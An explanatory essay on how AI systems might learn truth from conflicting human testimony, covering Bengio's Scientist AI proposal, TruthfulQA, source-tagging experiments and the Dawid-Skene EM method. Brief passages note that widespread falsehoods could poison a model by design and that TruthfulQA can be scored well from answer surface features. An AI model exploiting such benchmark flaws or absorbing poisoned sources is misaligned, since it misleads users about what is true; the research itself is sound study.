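# Learning what is true from what people say, when no one can supply the answers

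## What people say, what is so, and which questions have an answer

Learning from testimony means working out what is true when most of the evidence consists of people's claims. Judges, historians and survey researchers have always had to do this. The builders of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now have to do it on a far larger scale, because most of the text these models learn from records what somebody claimed. Builders can check claims about some subjects against a known correct answer, which researchers call ground truth, but nobody can supply one for many others, such as what people want or why a government fell.

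Claims can conflict even where an answer exists. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with Carnegie Mellon University and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods, with Harvard and 2005, and Llama gave one about playing games, with MIT and 2007. A reader who knows nothing else can still deduce that at least two of the answers are wrong, since a dissertation has only one title. All three are wrong, because the dissertation has a different title and dates from 2001. Anyone with a copy can check this without deciding which chatbot to trust.

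Each of the three answers is a communication act, the event of a particular agent saying or writing something. We know for certain that DeepSeek produced the words "Harvard University in 2005" and that they are false. "Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001" is a factual statement, a claim about the world itself that is true or false whoever asserts it. The copy on the library shelf is direct evidence, which is any measurement, proof, computation or physical trace that does not depend on someone asserting the claim. If every copy burned, the title would become a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that we can only infer from what we do observe. We would then infer a posterior probability for each candidate title, which is its probability given the evidence.

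Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award and is now scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, described this difficulty in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin had suggested that a system might use what people said to predict a set of statements already established as true. Bengio agreed, but added that no such set exists for most of the topics we would like predictions about, including psychology, history, society and what people actually want. "Usually the only thing we have are communication acts", he said, and these often contradict each other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented his proposal, Scientist AI, as a system that learns to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026)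 gave the proposal a mathematical form.

### What a next-word predictor learns

Ordinary language models first learn to imitate what people write. In pretraining, the program reads a huge body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training then adjusts the program to raise the probability of the word the writer used. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose that 70 of every 100 texts on some question give answer A and 30 give answer B, and that B is true. A program that assigns 70% to A and 30% to B has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that assigns 99% to B has an average penalty of 3.23. Training therefore pushes the program towards the 70/30 split, and would do the same if A were true, because the facts affect the penalty only through their effect on what people write.

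The same program will continue an astronomy textbook differently from a flat-earth forum, so a user can often get a true answer by making the surrounding text look like a careful writer's work. But the answer is still a prediction of what such a writer would write. Bengio made this point to Wiblin, saying that one can ask an ordinary model for a different persona but still gets what a person would say, which may be deceptive.

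Measurements support this description of pretrained models. *Perplexity* is a score that rises as a model assigns lower probability to a text. If a model has captured how people talk, its perplexity on human replies should be close to its perplexity on its own replies. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that the two are nearly equal for pretrained models. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to be useful assistants, assigned markedly lower probability to human text than to their own. The further training moved them away from imitating people, but not necessarily towards truth, since much of it rewards replies that people say they like.

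Not every false output comes from copying false text. Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model should make errors even if its training text contained none. Their argument turns the model into a judge of validity. Take a collection that is half valid sentences and half random errors, and call a sentence valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. The share of errors in what the model generates then satisfies

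error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous sentences and δ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after pretraining. Birthdays show the force of this. No pattern links a name to a date, so the model cannot tell a valid birthday from an invalid one that it has never seen, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, one should expect invented dates for at least a fifth of them. An obscure dissertation title looks like a fact of the same sort. Errors of this kind scatter, as the three chatbots' answers did, whereas errors learned from people tend to agree with each other.

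Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, isolated the kind that people pass on. They called a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood on the model's training text, and contrasted it with plain incompetence, such as GPT-3's failure to multiply 1241 by 123. They wrote 817 questions that some humans would answer falsely because of a misconception, on subjects from health and law to superstition. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of them, against 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse: the largest GPT-Neo/J was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. That is what one would expect if growth improves imitation. To check that odd phrasing was not the cause, the team changed one to three words in each question so that it became ordinary trivia, and on these controls larger models did better. (The 58% flatters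 the models, because "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.)

By 2025, larger models no longer did worse on the benchmark, according to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a post by its makers. This was apparently true even of models without further training, although these still scored well below assistants of similar general ability. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. So the forecast that better imitators tell more popular falsehoods failed as models grew. A likely reason is that the training text also contains many corrections of popular falsehoods, and a better imitator can recognise a question that invites one. The improvement is not steady, however. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples whose truth or falsity is obvious, such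 as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true.

TruthfulQA scores have also become hard to interpret. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers replaced that version with pairs of one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored better on the pairs, so the makers doubted that models had been exploiting the flaw. But the pairs can also be partly solved without the questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, fitted a classifier to six surface features of the answers, such as negation, hedging and length, and it picked the true answer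 68.9% of the time. Some of this is to be expected, because the right reply to a misconception is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 of the 790 pairs on which the features barely help. *BenchMarker* (2026) detected 47% of its sampled TruthfulQA items online, where models may have read them in training, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some reference answers are wrong or out of date. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is truthful. The distinction between falsehoods that training rewards and falsehoods that come from ignorance has held up better than the test.

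### How much one report is worth

A system that aims at the truth needs a rule for moving from "someone said X" to a probability for X. Bayes' rule supplies it. Write R for the event that a particular source reports X. In odds form the rule reads

P(X | R) / P(not X | R) = [P(X) / P(not X)] × [P(R | X) / P(R | not X)]

The left side is the odds on X after the report. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if X is true divided by its probability if X is false. A report that is about as likely whether X is true or false has a ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds, even if the speaker is sincere.

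A mediocre source can be very informative. Suppose a source gives the right birthday half the time and otherwise names one of the other 364 dates at random, and it names 4 April. Before the report, the odds on that date were 1 to 364. The probability of the report is 1/2 if 4 April is right and 1/728 if it is wrong, a ratio of 364, so the odds rise to even. If a second source of the same quality makes its mistakes independently and also names 4 April, the odds become 364 to 1. Agreement is strong evidence here because there are 364 wrong dates, and two sources making independent mistakes would rarely pick the same one.

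The shape of the Earth is the opposite case, and Bengio used it to explain his proposal to Wiblin. If somebody says that the Earth is flat, this directly establishes only that they said so. Even if a great many people say it, the explanation that best fits the rest of the evidence may be that they belong to a group that holds a false belief for psychological and cultural reasons. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a 2025 statement in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². It adds to the data only the fact that the society said this.

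As an invented example, let everything else known about the planet put the prior odds on a flat Earth at 1 to 1,000,000. If the Earth were flat, somebody would surely publish a page saying so, which gives the page a probability of 1. If the Earth is round and a society exists to promote the flat-Earth view, the probability of the page is still about 0.99. Finding the page therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.01.

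If a thousand members of the society post the same claim, an analyst who multiplies the odds by 1/0.99 for each post will raise them about 23,000-fold, to roughly 1 in 43, which is absurd. Multiplying is valid only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one source's error gives no information about another's. The members' errors fail this condition because they have a common origin. Anyone who knows that the society exists expects the posts whatever the shape of the Earth, so after the first few, each further post has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

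In both examples the answer depends on P(R | not X), the chance that people would make the claim if it were false. We can't get this number from the text of the claim. For the flat Earth, we can judge it from what we know independently about the planet and the society, but for a person's motives, or a battle with three surviving accounts, we have to estimate it from the same testimony it is supposed to correct.

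### Four kinds of question

Bayes' rule also presupposes that X is something that can be true or false. The system Bengio and colleagues describe assigns probabilities only to valid statements, which assert a property of the world that is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid, although nobody yet knows whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are invalid.

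Adding context can usually make an invalid statement valid. The paper rewrites the sentence about red in two ways, as a report that Bengio said it and as the statement that he prefers red to other colours. The report is a communication act, and a recording would establish it. The second statement is a claim about his mind, and his remark is only evidence for it, since he might have been joking or being polite. A system that took the report as proof of the preference would make the same error as one that took "someone said the Earth is flat" as proof that the Earth is flat.

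Questions about events that left traces are the easiest to answer. A dissertation has a title page, and rain leaves readings in a gauge. The paper would call statements about such events observable, a class that includes whatever someone may directly observe and whatever can be deduced from it. A statement can be observable even if nobody has observed it. What an examiner asked at a thesis defence a century ago has a definite answer, but if no minutes survive, no method will recover it with confidence, and a method should instead give a probability for each candidate answer.

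Private mental states leave no such direct trace. The question of whether the candidate enjoyed writing the dissertation presumably has an answer too, and the candidate is best placed to give it, but no one else can check that testimony against the enjoyment itself. Bengio and colleagues class agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and accept that we can generally only infer their probability.

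They do have a way to keep such inferences within what the evidence supports, which is to make statements about probability, such as "given this data, the posterior probability that she enjoyed it is below 0.3". Once the data and the prior are fixed, this statement is mathematically true or false, even though her enjoyment stays hidden. With enough computation, a system can therefore be right or wrong about how far the evidence goes. But if the prior is bad or the data are thin, it can compute the posterior perfectly and still be badly wrong about whether she enjoyed it.

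Researchers define a construct, such as the trait of conscientiousness or an attitude like trust in government, by a pattern of answers and behaviour rather than a single event or thought. They can define the same construct in more than one way, so two questionnaires may rank the same people differently without either containing a mistake. "Is Anna conscientious?" has no answer until somebody chooses a measure. The question then becomes something like "Would Anna score in the top quarter on this questionnaire?", which a researcher can check by giving her the questionnaire.

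Bengio and colleagues ask that their system never confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule it out, and that it express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. For constructs, this is safer than silently picking a definition. But if the system gives a 60% probability that Anna is conscientious, the user can't tell from the number alone whether it reflects doubt about Anna or doubt about what "conscientious" means. More testimony about Anna can reduce only the doubt about Anna.

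The remaining claims are evaluative, such as that the dissertation is excellent, that red is the best colour, or that torture is wrong. People disagree about whether any fact could make such claims true. Lin and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by asking factual questions and applying a strict standard of literal truth, under which claims that hold only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", count as false. That standard works for astrology, but it would not settle whether torture is wrong.

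Ordinary sentences often mix these kinds. "The revolution failed because people had lost faith in its leaders" contains an event that left traces (the government fell on a certain date), states of mind, a construct (faith in leaders, however one measures it) and, in the word "failed", a judgement. One probability for the whole sentence would not show which part the evidence supports, so it is better to split the sentence first and estimate a probability for each part.

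### Whether a moral claim can be true

Bengio and colleagues raise an objection to their own approach, which is that rewriting evaluative claims as facts about speakers may seem to take sides in an old philosophical dispute. On this objection, any procedure that sorts statements into valid and invalid must assume either that contested moral claims have a definite truth value or that they have none. The second view, called *non-cognitivism*, is itself controversial. Either assumption would build an answer to a disputed question into the system's data.

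They reply that the records need neither assumption. Everyone can agree that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false, whatever they think about the status of "torture is wrong". The system can store the utterance and learn from it, as it can from "Hello!", without taking a position on ethics. They acknowledge that if contested moral claims do have truth values, the system has no guarantee of converging to the moral truth, any more than human scientists have. Their argument for accuracy covers only determinate claims.

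The reply works for storing statements, but it is less convincing once the system has to explain them. Whenever someone asserts a claim, a component called the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible causes of the assertion. That is the right treatment for "the Earth is flat", but for "torture is wrong" somebody must first decide whether the sentence makes a claim about the world in the relevant sense. If they decide it does, the system will assign a probability to torture being wrong and use its wrongness to explain why people condemn it, and a non-cognitivist will object. If they treat the sentence like "Red is the best color", the system will explain the condemnations by the speakers' attitudes alone, and a moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are simply true, will object. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this stage but no finished algorithm, so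 whoever builds it must make the choice.

The main intended use is a filter that estimates whether an action would cause harm. Designers supply the evaluative part by specifying in words which outcome counts as harmful, and the system estimates the probability of that outcome. The paper calls this specification a very difficult normative decision and does not attempt to resolve it. Bengio (2025) gave the same answer in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* when a listener asked how such a filter could work without some knowledge of human values. He said that who defines right and wrong "should be a social choice", hopefully a democratic one. Here too, others know what the members of a society want from that choice mainly from what those members say.

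## Recording who said what, and whether a model heeds the record

To judge how likely people are to make a claim when it is false, a system needs to know who made it, where and when. Web text often omits this or mentions it only in passing. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose rewriting all the text before training, which they call *epistemic contextualization*. The Scientist AI would learn only from the rewritten text.

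### Two kinds of record

Contextualization turns each source into records, each worded to show that it is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation contains a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Everything else is recorded as a communication act. That record names the agent and includes metadata (the source, venue and time). It may also identify the utterance as a claim about the world, which "Hello!" is not.

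*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, although it does not. The metadata should let the system give more weight to sources that have proved reliable.

The default is cautious because one filing error does much more harm than the other. The system treats every record in its dataset D as true and aims to estimate the posterior P(x | D) of each statement x. If a false claim x enters D as a factual observation, then P(x | D) = 1, and no further evidence can lower it. If a true measurement enters as a communication act, the system loses some evidence, but it can still give the measurement a high probability, for instance if independent records agree with it.

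Bengio and colleagues, who give requirements but no finished algorithm, describe the process as automated, and at the scale of the web it would have to be. If a program wrongly filed just one record in 10,000 as a factual observation, a dataset of a billion records would contain 100,000 unverified claims treated as certain. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors will occur, and recommend data-quality checks and more abstention in safety-critical use. But the posterior is calculated as if the misfiled records were true, so somebody has to add the extra doubt from outside.

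Deciding what to record as fact takes judgement. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but astronomers inferred this from many measurements, and most of us know it because they told us. Elsewhere, the paper classifies communicated scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system need not accept the current consensus. It also allows the designers to give some scientific statements a factual meaning. With the same permission, an astronomer of Ptolemy's time would have recorded as fact that the Sun orbits the Earth.

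### One passage, line by line

Suppose that Ruth Hale, an invented reporter, wrote this in the equally invented *Harbour Gazette* of 12 March 1987:

> The pier gauge read 4.1 metres at six on Tuesday morning. Tom Beck, the harbourmaster, told me, "My father always said, 'The 1953 flood covered the church steps.'" At this rate we'll all need gills by Easter.

A program that follows the definition would produce three communication acts and no factual observations. Each record would also list the *Gazette* as its venue and 12 March 1987 as its date.

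| Sentence | Record | What remains latent |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge reading | Ruth Hale stated: the pier gauge read 4.1 m at 06:00 on 10 March 1987. | Whether the gauge showed 4.1 m, and whether the water stood that high |
| The flood | Ruth Hale stated: Tom Beck told her that his father always said that the 1953 flood covered the church steps. | Whether Beck told her this, whether his father said it, and whether the water covered the steps |
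| The gills | Ruth Hale wrote: "At this rate we shall all need gills by Easter." (Not marked as a claim.) | Whether she was joking, and what she thought about the water level |

The program has already had to interpret the text. It turned "Tuesday" into 10 March by counting back from the date of the issue, and "six" into 06:00. If Hale had filed her copy a week earlier, the record would attribute to her a claim about the wrong day. Keeping her exact words beside the interpreted version would at least let somebody find the mistake later.

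The builders could also record the gauge reading as a factual observation, but only from a different source. If they have the gauge logger's data file, they can record that the logger stored 4.1 m at that time. They would then have two records of one event, and the system could check Hale's accuracy on such points.

### Where the filing gets hard

The flood sentence is nested testimony, a report of a report. The *Gazette* records only one communication act, Hale's. A program might extract "Tom Beck's father said that the 1953 flood covered the church steps" and store it as a communication act with the father as the source. That would take Hale's word, and Beck's, as proof that the father spoke, which is the mistake contextualization is meant to prevent. The layers also affect the probability, because Hale, Beck and his father could each have made an error, and a record that names only the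 father omits the other two. If each of them reports correctly nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance that all three did so is 0.9³, or about 73%.

Real chains of attribution are longer. Fornasiere and colleagues open their overview with a sentence from "Democritus, apud Dionysius of Alexandria, per Eusebius", meaning that Eusebius quotes Dionysius quoting Democritus. Dionysius lived more than six centuries after Democritus. A program that reads the overview observes only that Fornasiere and colleagues printed the sentence in March 2026, and every earlier link is a latent variable.

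Irony makes it hard to decide whether an utterance is a claim. A human reader can usually tell from tone or circumstances, but the text may contain neither. If someone writes "Lovely weather" during a storm and the program marks it as a claim, the Explainer has to assess whether lovely weather led them to write it. If the program fails to mark a sincere claim, the system need not assess whether it is true.

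Recording the venue helps a lot with fiction. If the record shows that a sentence came from a detective novel, there is little reason to think the murder it describes happened. But novels also contain true sentences about real streets and wars. Readers also copy lines from novels onto web pages without naming the book, and the record then lists the web page as the venue.

The recorded author can be wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". If the second record came from a letter that was forged in 1850, the record is false, but the system will treat it as certain. An anonymous post has no name to enter, although the definition requires a named agent. A safer record would contain only what the builders observed, such as that their software downloaded this text from this address on this date. The signature would then be one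 more claim inside the text, and the author's identity would be latent. The system would lose information in the many cases where the byline is right, because it would have to infer who wrote what before it could learn who is reliable.

Measurements are also hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues expect the dataset to include observations from medical studies and replicated experimental measurements. Builders who work from text will mostly find these in published articles, where, for example, a researcher states that a patient's blood pressure fell. Under the strict reading of the definition, that statement is a communication act. If the builders apply the strict reading everywhere, they will have few factual observations outside mathematics, computing and whatever raw instrument data they can obtain. If they relax it for journals, they will record fabricated results as certain. Requiring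 replication is a reasonable compromise, but the builders also learn of replications through reports.

### Tags made of random letters

Recording who said what would be wasted work if networks ignored the labels. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest early test of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They *fine-tuned* Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, which means they trained it further on a small dataset of their own. The dataset had six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did.

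The researchers replaced the people's names with meaningless aliases and added definitions, each linking an alias to a name. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. One tag appeared only with correct definitions, so if it linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" in other documents fitted Cleopatra. The other tag appeared only with wrong definitions, so if it linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about "abc" fitted somebody else. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn which source was reliable only by comparing the definitions with the answers.

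In a second stage of fine-tuning, the model saw definitions of new aliases under both tags, with no questions that could confirm or refute them. When later asked about these aliases, it answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with fresh tags, aliases and groupings of people. Nothing in the second stage rewarded learning more from one tag than the other, and the training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text.

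The effect appeared in models with about one billion parameters or more and grew with size. It also appeared in three other model families. But several details limit how useful it is to someone building contextualized data.

The oddest result involves a third tag, which the model had never seen before the second stage. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions under this unknown tag than on those under the reliable one, though a system that weighs testimony correctly should rank a proven source above an unknown one. The researchers could not explain the result, which disappeared when they trained on both stages' data together. In the two-stage design, at least, the first stage seems to have taught the model to discount the unreliable source, with no sign that it taught extra trust in the reliable one.

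The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted accuracy. When a tag was right half the time, it had no effect, and the model went by whether a definition matched the answers. At 95%, the tag outweighed the answers. The model absorbed the rare false definitions under the good tag more than the rare true ones under the bad tag, even though its training data included five answered questions about each alias that could have corrected it. A good reputation should raise the probability of a claim, but it should not outweigh direct evidence against the claim.

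The label's position also mattered. On the direct questions, the effect vanished unless the person's name came last in the definition, so a label placed after the claim did nothing. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recover which tag an alias had come with, but it failed for the standard word order. The model had apparently learned more from one source than from the other without storing in usable form which source each claim came from. If that holds generally, developers could not find and remove what a network had learned from a source later exposed as fraudulent, and would have to retrain the network from the records.

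"Reliable" in this experiment meant consistent with the rest of the training data. The researchers could equate that with truth only because they had written the answers. They warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could poison a model, by accident or by design, because these also appear to be consistently supported. A forum whose members all repeat one another would look like a good source.

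### Web addresses in pretraining

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a toy dataset and asked for a test on realistic text. The closest test comes from work on faster pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They trained the model to predict the text but not the domain, and left the domains out of the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. A model trained without domains averaged 55.7 on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

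On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions and one of the ten benchmarks, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. This is weak evidence that the model had learned whom to believe. The ordinary model reached 37.8 both with the extra text alone and when a filter chose its documents. Gao and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and a score near 36% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

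When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7. The benefit therefore didn't depend on information about Wikipedia's reputation, only on marking which documents came from the same place. This fits the result with random tags in the fine-tuning experiment, and it is encouraging for contextualization, because a consistent identifier would be enough even for a source nobody has heard of. But short topic labels written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, at 56.6, though they contain no information about who is speaking. Most of the benefit may therefore come from sorting documents by subject and style, and Gao and colleagues leave open whether their model learned anything about the quality of each group.

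Putting a web address in front of a question also changed the model's answers. On a test of common-sense knowledge with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. An address that Gao and colleagues invented, factquizmaster.com, also helped. A false address can therefore influence a model as a real one does, so the accuracy of the metadata matters as much as its presence.

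Later results were mixed. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a model of similar size on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. With full web addresses in its training data, it matched the ordinary model after 60 billion tokens, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the gain almost vanished (46.9 against 46.7 for the ordinary model). They could not reproduce the result of Gao and colleagues' recipe, possibly because they used different data and test software.

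They also tried labeling each page with a score for its educational quality, which sounds closer to reliability, and found no benefit. That score had only three levels. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a score at least ten times finer, and this sped up training about as much as the address did. Using both labels together brought no lasting further gain. Similarly, Gao and colleagues lost about half of their improvement when they cut each domain down to its ending, such as "org". Labeling text only as "news" or "forum" is therefore probably not worth the effort, though identifying the particular outlet might be.

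Training with labels can also harm a model if the labels are missing later. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages. Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. The labels revealed some or all of these choices, and half of the training sentences had no labels. The researchers then gave the models the start of an unlabelled sentence and measured how often the models finished it grammatically.

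| Labels during training | Start of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| Three of five | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With short beginnings, the models that had seen detailed labels failed almost completely. Probes of their activations showed that they could not identify which grammar the text came from, whereas the model trained without labels could. They had relied on the label instead of learning to recognise the source from a few symbols. Mixing in unlabelled examples did not prevent this, even when they made up half of the data. This reliance on labels may also explain why Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi saw gains only with long prompts. A truth-seeking system will meet plenty of short anonymous text, and these results suggest that training on well-labelled records could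 make it worse at guessing where such text came from.

None of these pretraining experiments varied the accuracy of the sources while keeping their subject and style the same, which is the comparison needed to test contextualization. An experiment could do this by inventing several hundred outlets that write about the same events in the same style, making some of them wrong more often, and testing which claims the model treats as true about events that only one outlet covered.

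### Claims that come with a warning

The most direct label is a statement that the text is false. When a model trained on a false document learns its content despite such a warning, researchers call this *negation neglect*. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had seen a hint of it in a side experiment, where they replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and trained the model only on the definitions. The model had learned the "is" statements better when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country.

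A user of the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan, described fine-tuning runs inspired by a recent paper on negation neglect. Putting "The document below is false" before a document made little difference to what the model came to believe. With framings of roughly equal length, attributing the document to a known fiction author lowered belief significantly, as did adding a credible expert's statement that it was false. The post is informal and gives no figures, so it can only suggest what to investigate. The suggested explanation is that novels and expert rebuttals are common in ordinary training text, while bare denials of a whole document are rare.

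Next-word training also gives a simpler reason to expect the problem. The warning is a few words long, while the document may run to hundreds. The model lowers its loss by predicting all of those words, and storing the document's content helps it do so whether or not a warning comes first. Nothing in the loss penalizes the model for using that content in later answers.

If gabeorosan's result holds up, it favours recording a claim's source and date over marking the claim with a one-word code for "unverified". Unlike the code, "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" resembles attributions that appear many times in a model's training data, and it gives a reason to doubt the claim.

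Even where a model reads the warning in its prompt, it may not discount enough. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two open models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt named the option that an independent predictor had chosen. It added that the predictor is right with a stated probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Bayes' rule then gives the prediction a likelihood ratio of

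r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r)

When the stated reliability r is 25%, the ratio is 1, so the prediction should change nothing. When r is 0, the ratio is 0, so the reader should rule out the predicted option. In both cases, merely naming an option shifted both models substantially towards it.

Models do better when they have to choose between sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) put conflicting claims into prompts and found that models clearly prefer sources presumed more credible, even when they are allowed to decline to answer. Models' answers about which sources they prefer did not match their behaviour. A new fine-tuning method, combined with a prompt about credibility, taught models to ignore how often a claim was repeated while keeping their original preferences among sources.

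So models can rank sources and still give the weak ones too much weight. The extra weight may be harmless for a single document, but it compounds over many copies, as it did with the thousand flat-Earth posts. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that in a contextualized dataset, each further copy of a post would only teach the system more about the people who write such posts. The experiments with ordinary training give no reason to expect this from labels alone.

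LawZero tells the public that the Scientist AI "tracks where a claim came from and weighs the evidence". This is a fair description of the design, but while the tracking can be done by keeping records, the model has to learn to weigh the evidence through training. The design does not use ordinary next-word training for this, and Bengio and colleagues do not intend to start from a pretrained language model. They suggest, however, that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could provide early evidence on whether their approach leads to more accurate reasoning. Such an experiment would cost far less than building the full system.

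## Estimating the truth and the reliability of sources together

Once the records show who said what, somebody has to decide how much weight each speaker deserves. Take a yes/no question with even prior odds. One source answers yes and is right 90% of the time. Two others answer no, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are conditionally independent, the yes multiplies the odds on yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each no divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds become

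9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 9 / 2.25 = 4

so yes has a probability of 80%, although it lost the vote. It would take six of the weaker sources to outweigh the strong one.

This calculation starts from known accuracies. If we had the correct answers to some earlier questions, we could estimate each source's accuracy by counting its mistakes. Without such answers the problem is circular, because we need the truth to tell which sources are reliable, and we can only learn the truth from reliable sources. Truth discovery methods estimate the answers and the sources' reliability together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure that most of these methods share. They start with a guess about the sources, such as that all are equally reliable, and use it to choose the most likely answers. They then score the sources against those answers, choose again with the new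 scores, and repeat until little changes.

### Dawid and Skene's model

The standard version comes from medicine, where patients' records may contain errors. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response is unavailable.

In Dawid and Skene's model, every observer s has a table of rates e_s(k | c), each the probability that s answers k when the true category is c. A doctor who misses one fever in ten but never reports a false one has e(no | yes) = 0.1 and e(yes | no) = 0. Each category c also has a prevalence p_c, the share of cases that truly belong to it. The true category z_j of case j is a latent variable, meaning that it is not observed.

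*Expectation-maximization*, or EM, fits the model by alternating two steps. The expectation step takes the current error rates as correct and applies Bayes' rule to each case:

P(z_j = c | answers) ∝ p_c × ∏_s e_s(y_sj | c)

Here y_sj is the answer that s gave on case j, the product runs over everyone who answered, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The maximization step takes these probabilities as correct and recomputes the rates:

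e_s(k | c) = [sum of P(z_j = c) over cases where s answered k] / [sum of P(z_j = c) over all cases s answered]

The new p_c is the average of P(z_j = c) over all cases. In this second step, a case with a 70% probability of fever counts as 0.7 of a fever case and 0.3 of a healthy one. If we knew the truth, every probability would be 0 or 1 and the step would be ordinary counting.

In an invented example, Ada, Ben and Cal answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions, and the true answer is yes for half of them. Ada is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 70%, whichever answer is true, and they err independently. On average, all three agree on 510 questions, Ada is outvoted on 110, Ben on 150 and Cal on 230. An analyst who sees only their answers starts by treating the majority answer to each question as correct. Ada is in the majority on 890 questions, so the analyst's first estimate of her accuracy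 is 89%. The first estimates for Ben and Cal are 85% and 77%.

The analyst then reconsiders the 110 questions on which Ada disagreed with both Ben and Cal. The odds that Ben and Cal were right are (0.85/0.15) × (0.77/0.23) / (0.89/0.11) = 2.34, a probability of 70%. In the next count, Ada therefore gets 0.3 of a correct answer for each of these questions instead of nothing.

| Estimated accuracy | Ada | Ben | Cal |
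|---|---|---|---|
| From the majority vote | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| After one round of EM | 0.878 | 0.824 | 0.724 |
| After two rounds | 0.879 | 0.817 | 0.710 |
| Where the rounds lead | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.700 |

All three estimates come within 0.001 of the true values after about 30 rounds. Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure". No round can make the observed answers less probable under the model, but with less tidy data EM can settle on a solution that is better than any similar one but not the best overall.

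In this example the final answers match the majority vote, but the analyst gets a better idea of which ones to doubt. Where Ada disagrees with both Ben and Cal, the probability that Ben and Cal are right falls to 51%. A majority vote alone would not show that these 110 answers are almost as likely to be wrong as right.

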